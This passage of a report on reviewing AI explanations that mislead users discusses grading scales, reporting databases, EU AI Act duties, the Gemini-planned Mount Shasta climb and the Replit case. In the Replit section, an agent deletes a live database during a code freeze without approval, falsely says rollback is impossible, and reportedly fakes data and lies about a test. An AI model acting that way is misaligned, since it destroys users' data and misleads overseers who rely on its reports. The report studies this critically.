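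Reviewers of suspected drug side effects face a similar problem, and they grade how confident they are that the drug caused the reaction. The World Health Organization's drug-monitoring system has grades that run from "certain" to "unlikely", and separate categories for reports with too little information. Reviewers ask whether the reaction followed the drug and whether an illness could explain it. They also ask whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it returned when the patient took it again. A review of a misled decision has no equivalent of the last two questions, because a doctor who has learned the diagnosis can't make the decision again without that knowledge. The replay is the nearest substitute, but it uses different people, so a scale for grading whether an explanation contributed to a wrong decision should leave out "certain".

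| Grade | What it would take in Anna's case |
|---|---|
| Probable | The doctor changed her mind after seeing the explanation, her notes repeat its reasons, no other cause seems sufficient, and the replay shows a clear effect |
| Possible | She changed her mind after seeing the explanation, but the answer alone or another cause could account for it |
| Unlikely | She had decided before the output appeared, or her notes give an unrelated reason |
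| Can't be assessed | Nobody saved the explanation, or nobody knows whether she saw it |

From the log alone, reviewers could grade the explanation's contribution only as "possible". They should grade the AI's answer separately, because it may have contributed to the wrong decision even if the explanation didn't. Two reviewers should grade each case independently, because the physicians in Penda's evaluation agreed poorly even on whether a clinician had made an error.

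### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The deletion happened during a "code freeze", when nobody was supposed to change the system. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

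Lemkin is the main source for what the agent said about recovery. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July, in which he wrote that the agent had told him a rollback, a return to an earlier saved version, was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback then worked. Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, but in both accounts he got it back. Both outlets drew on his posts, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. His account is still credible, because admitting that the data had survived made his complaint less dramatic.

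The agent's explanation could have misled Lemkin only into delaying the rollback, since the agent carried out the deletion without his approval. Its answer was that recovery was impossible, and its explanation was that no versions were left. *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, states that the false claim delayed recovery. The delay was probably short, because his posts about the deletion and the successful rollback are a day apart.

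The user might have been able to tell that the agent's claim about rollback was wrong. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback function that says it covers "any database changes". If users could read that description on 18 July, he could have checked the claim in minutes. He also had reason to distrust the agent, having complained that it had spent the day inventing data and reports and lying about a test. But the claim was consistent with what he could see, since his data had gone.

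Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged the agent and found out it was wrong. Because this is a judgement in hindsight, reviewers should give more weight to what he wrote before the rollback worked.

On this evidence, the agent's answer probably contributed to the delay, and its explanation possibly did. He might have been just as discouraged if the agent had only said "rollback won't work here". Replit could test this by putting other developers in the same situation, with and without the claim that versions had been destroyed, and timing how long they take to try a rollback.

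According to Fortune, the agent also explained the deletion by admitting to "panicking" when its queries came back empty. Reviewers can use a log to confirm the queries and commands, but not the panic. They shouldn't treat such an explanation as a finding about the cause, for the same reason that they shouldn't trust Claude's schoolbook account of how it added two numbers.

### The Mount Shasta climb

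In August 2026, three novice climbers got lost on Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot volcano in California, and needed rescue. They had planned their ascent with Google's Gemini assistant. The county sheriff's office, quoted in ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), said that Gemini had advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed, and called their heavy reliance on it a "critical misstep". Fox Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways* gives the fullest timeline, based on a US Forest Service press release.

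| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 a.m. | They leave camp with food and water for an eight-hour climb |
| 1 p.m. | They reach 11,000 feet, discuss turning back and continue |
| 3 p.m. | At about 12,800 feet, one group of climbers advises them to turn back and another encourages them to go on |
| 7 p.m. | They reach the summit |
| 8 p.m. | Off route after their navigation phone has died, they call for help |
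| Midnight | They stop for the night at about 11,000 feet, one with an injured knee |

Rangers advise climbers to turn back at noon. By 11 a.m. the eight hours had passed and the party was still below 11,000 feet, so they had clear evidence the plan was wrong well before they got into trouble. Whatever Gemini had told them, they went on after discussing it themselves and after other climbers had warned them.

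It isn't clear who first estimated that the climb would take eight hours. Engadget's *PSA* attributes the estimate to Gemini, while the other accounts mention only an eight-hour plan. Gemini's advice on supplies may have been a reasonable answer if the climbers asked what to pack for an eight-hour climb. But if the estimate came from Gemini, the error was more serious, because the plan for the whole day depended on it. To find out, reviewers would need the conversation itself, including the climbers' questions.

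Only one of Gemini's reasons has been reported. The climbers told rangers that it had recommended simple carbohydrates over fats because fats "take too long to digest", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026). Fats do digest more slowly, but that only supports choosing one kind of food over another, not a small quantity of food, an eight-hour estimate or a late summit. The explanation is therefore unlikely to have caused the outcome, though Gemini's answers may have, most plausibly by leaving the climbers short of food and water.

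Officials didn't fully agree about Gemini's share of the blame. Nick Meyers, the Forest Service's lead climbing ranger, told Jefferson Public Radio that the information "wasn't terrible" and that the climbers had made bad decisions. After a night on the mountain, the climbers said they had relied too much on AI and too little on critical thinking. By then, the advice looked much worse than it would have if they had been back in camp by mid-afternoon.

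People also make these mistakes without a chatbot. Shasta usually has about a dozen rescues and one to three fatal accidents a year, according to Outside (2025). KOBI-TV's *3 hikers rescued from Mount Shasta* describes an earlier rescue of hikers who were running out of daylight, searched Google for a faster way down and got lost. The Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's *Mount Shasta Wilderness 2025 Search & Rescue Incident Narratives* describes two climbers on the same route who separated in a forecast storm, one of whom died. It lists five contributing causes, including unsuitable clothing and unfamiliar terrain, and doesn't mention AI. This kind of list also suits AI cases, because reviewers can include an AI's explanation without having to call it the cause.

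### Why users report few cases

The Shasta case became public because it ended in a rescue. Meyers knew of two other incidents on the mountain that year. One visitor had a very bad AI-generated map, and a woman was camping in a prohibited area because ChatGPT had told her she could. Rangers happened to meet both of them, but someone who follows bad advice and gets home safely has little reason to tell anyone.

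Users also have to notice an error before they can report it, which can be hard even for experts. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians learned whether each patient had recovered before moving on to the next.

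They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer was 50 for both. In the second experiment the drug was useless, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the right answer was zero.

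By following the label, physicians lost some of the evidence against it. In the first experiment, each physician left an average of only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how that group did without the drug. But physicians could still have noticed that treated patients recovered at about the same rate under both labels.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been sensible to defer to a system they had no reason to doubt, since they knew nothing about the disease. Every physician saw AI labels, so the experiments can't show whether labels from another source would have misled them less. The labels also came without explanations, and nobody measured reporting. Still, if physicians miss a false pattern when every result arrives within seconds, they will probably miss many in a clinic where results take months. An explanation could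 make this worse by giving them a reason to treat each bad result as an exception.

Even users who discover an error may blame themselves, fear a complaint or not know where to report it. Suppose explanations mislead 100 doctors in a year, 30 of them discover the error, 10 of those suspect the explanation and 4 report it. If a newspaper story doubles the share who report, the hospital receives 8 reports although the harm hasn't changed. Reports are useful for finding cases to review, but the hospital still needs random audits to estimate how often explanations mislead doctors. To collect more reports, it could send doctors the saved screen whenever an outcome label contradicts their decision and ask whether the explanation influenced them.

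### What reporting systems record

The two public databases that cover the Replit case have no separate field for the explanation in their entries. The third system in the table, the US regulator's form for problems with medical devices, doesn't have one either.

| System | What it records | Where a misleading explanation could appear |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Description, developer, deployer, people harmed, date, type of risk, main cause, timing, intent | The description |
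| OECD incident monitor | Summary, reasons for the classification, AI principles, industry, people harmed, type of harm, the system's task | The summary or the reasons |
| FDA device reports | Description of the event, with codes for the device problem and the patient's problem | The description |

The AI Incident Database's description of the Replit case mentions the false rollback claim, but the case's machine-assigned risk category is "lack of capability or robustness". The same classification scheme has a separate domain for human-computer interaction, which would suit a case where a false statement misled a user. Someone searching that domain for such cases would miss this one.

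The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports and uses AI to summarise and classify them. It counts an event as an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. OECD's *AI-Guided Hike Leads to Rescue on Mount Shasta* (2026) includes the climb because Gemini's advice on provisions "indirectly led" to the rescue. The entry doesn't mention the late summit, the dead phone or the warning to turn back. It is tagged "Transparency & explainability", but so is the entry on Replit, and the tag doesn't show whether an explanation misled anybody.

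OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) classifies the case as an incident partly because of "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered his data. The classification may well be right, but this AI-written reason for it is wrong. Anyone using this database to study misleading explanations should therefore check the original reports.

In the US, manufacturers and hospitals have to report certain deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, including injuries that result from user error. An injury could therefore qualify if a misleading explanation led a clinician to make a wrong decision. But the rules don't cover software under the exemption described earlier, which relies on clinicians to review the basis for each recommendation, so the reports leave out some of the tools whose explanations matter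 most.

All three systems could fill this gap by adding a few optional fields: the AI's answer, the explanation exactly as the user saw it, whether each was wrong, and a grade for how likely each is to have contributed to the wrong decision.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Article 14 requires developers of these systems to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the act calls automation bias. The act doesn't limit over-reliance or require anyone to measure it, and awareness alone may not change how a busy doctor decides.

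Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to monitor how it works, tell the developer and the authorities about serious incidents, and assign trained people to oversee it. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Anna's biopsy came after 12 months, so a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted hers before anyone knew there was a case to review. The act also doesn't list the explanation among the things that logs must contain.

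Under Article 73, developers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, and 10 if someone has died. They must report once they establish a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The link concerns the whole system, so nobody has to find out whether the explanation contributed. For medical devices, the act leaves most reports of physical harm to existing device law.

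Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. For example, a rejected job applicant can ask the employer what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. If the employer copies the AI's rationale into its explanation, any error in that rationale will mislead the applicant as well. The right covers only the uses the act lists, so it may not help a patient whose doctor used an AI skin tool.

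The Digital Omnibus amendments have delayed most of this. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Articles 73 and 86 are in a different chapter from the other two, but they also concern high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before those dates.

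The act doesn't list planning a climb or building an app as a high-risk use, so its high-risk duties would probably not have applied to either of the two real cases, even in Europe. It separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but an injured knee and a day without a database may not qualify.

### After a confirmed case

Once reviewers conclude that an explanation probably contributed to a wrong decision, the hospital should look for other people it may have misled. In Anna's case, the hospital could search the log for every "benign" answer that cited symmetry and a single colour. Specialists could then re-examine the photographs of patients whom doctors sent home, and call back those with suspicious moles. The hospital should also inform the doctors who received these answers, including those whose patients turned out to be healthy,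 because they may still believe that a symmetrical mole of one colour is safe. It should name the false inference, because a general warning to be careful with the tool could lead doctors to reject correct answers without teaching them which reason to distrust.

Replit responded quickly. NDTV reports that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and pointed out that users could restore a project from backups with one click. According to Fortune, the company also began separating test databases from live ones and worked on a planning mode in which the agent can't change code. Most of these measures make a deletion less likely or easier to undo. A visible restore button also helps against the false claim, because a user who sees it can test the claim without asking the agent. Preventing the claim would require the agent to check which backups exist before it answers.

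The right correction depends on what was wrong with the explanation. If a reason is false, the developer can remove it or make the system check its reasons against the record. Anna's explanation was true, so a fact check would not have caught the problem. The tool could instead add that some melanomas are also symmetrical and of one colour. But doctors might ignore that sentence after seeing it a hundred times, or it might lead them to order biopsies for many harmless moles.

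The hospital therefore has to measure again. Replaying Anna's case with the new wording is quick, but a developer can easily fix one case without improving the rest. The test also needs other melanomas the tool missed and some harmless moles it classified correctly. If the new wording passes, the hospital can introduce it for a random half of cases and compare how often doctors accept wrong answers and reject right ones in each half. Comparing with the months before the correction could mislead, because doctors who have just heard about a missed melanoma will probably be more careful for a while, whatever the explanation says.
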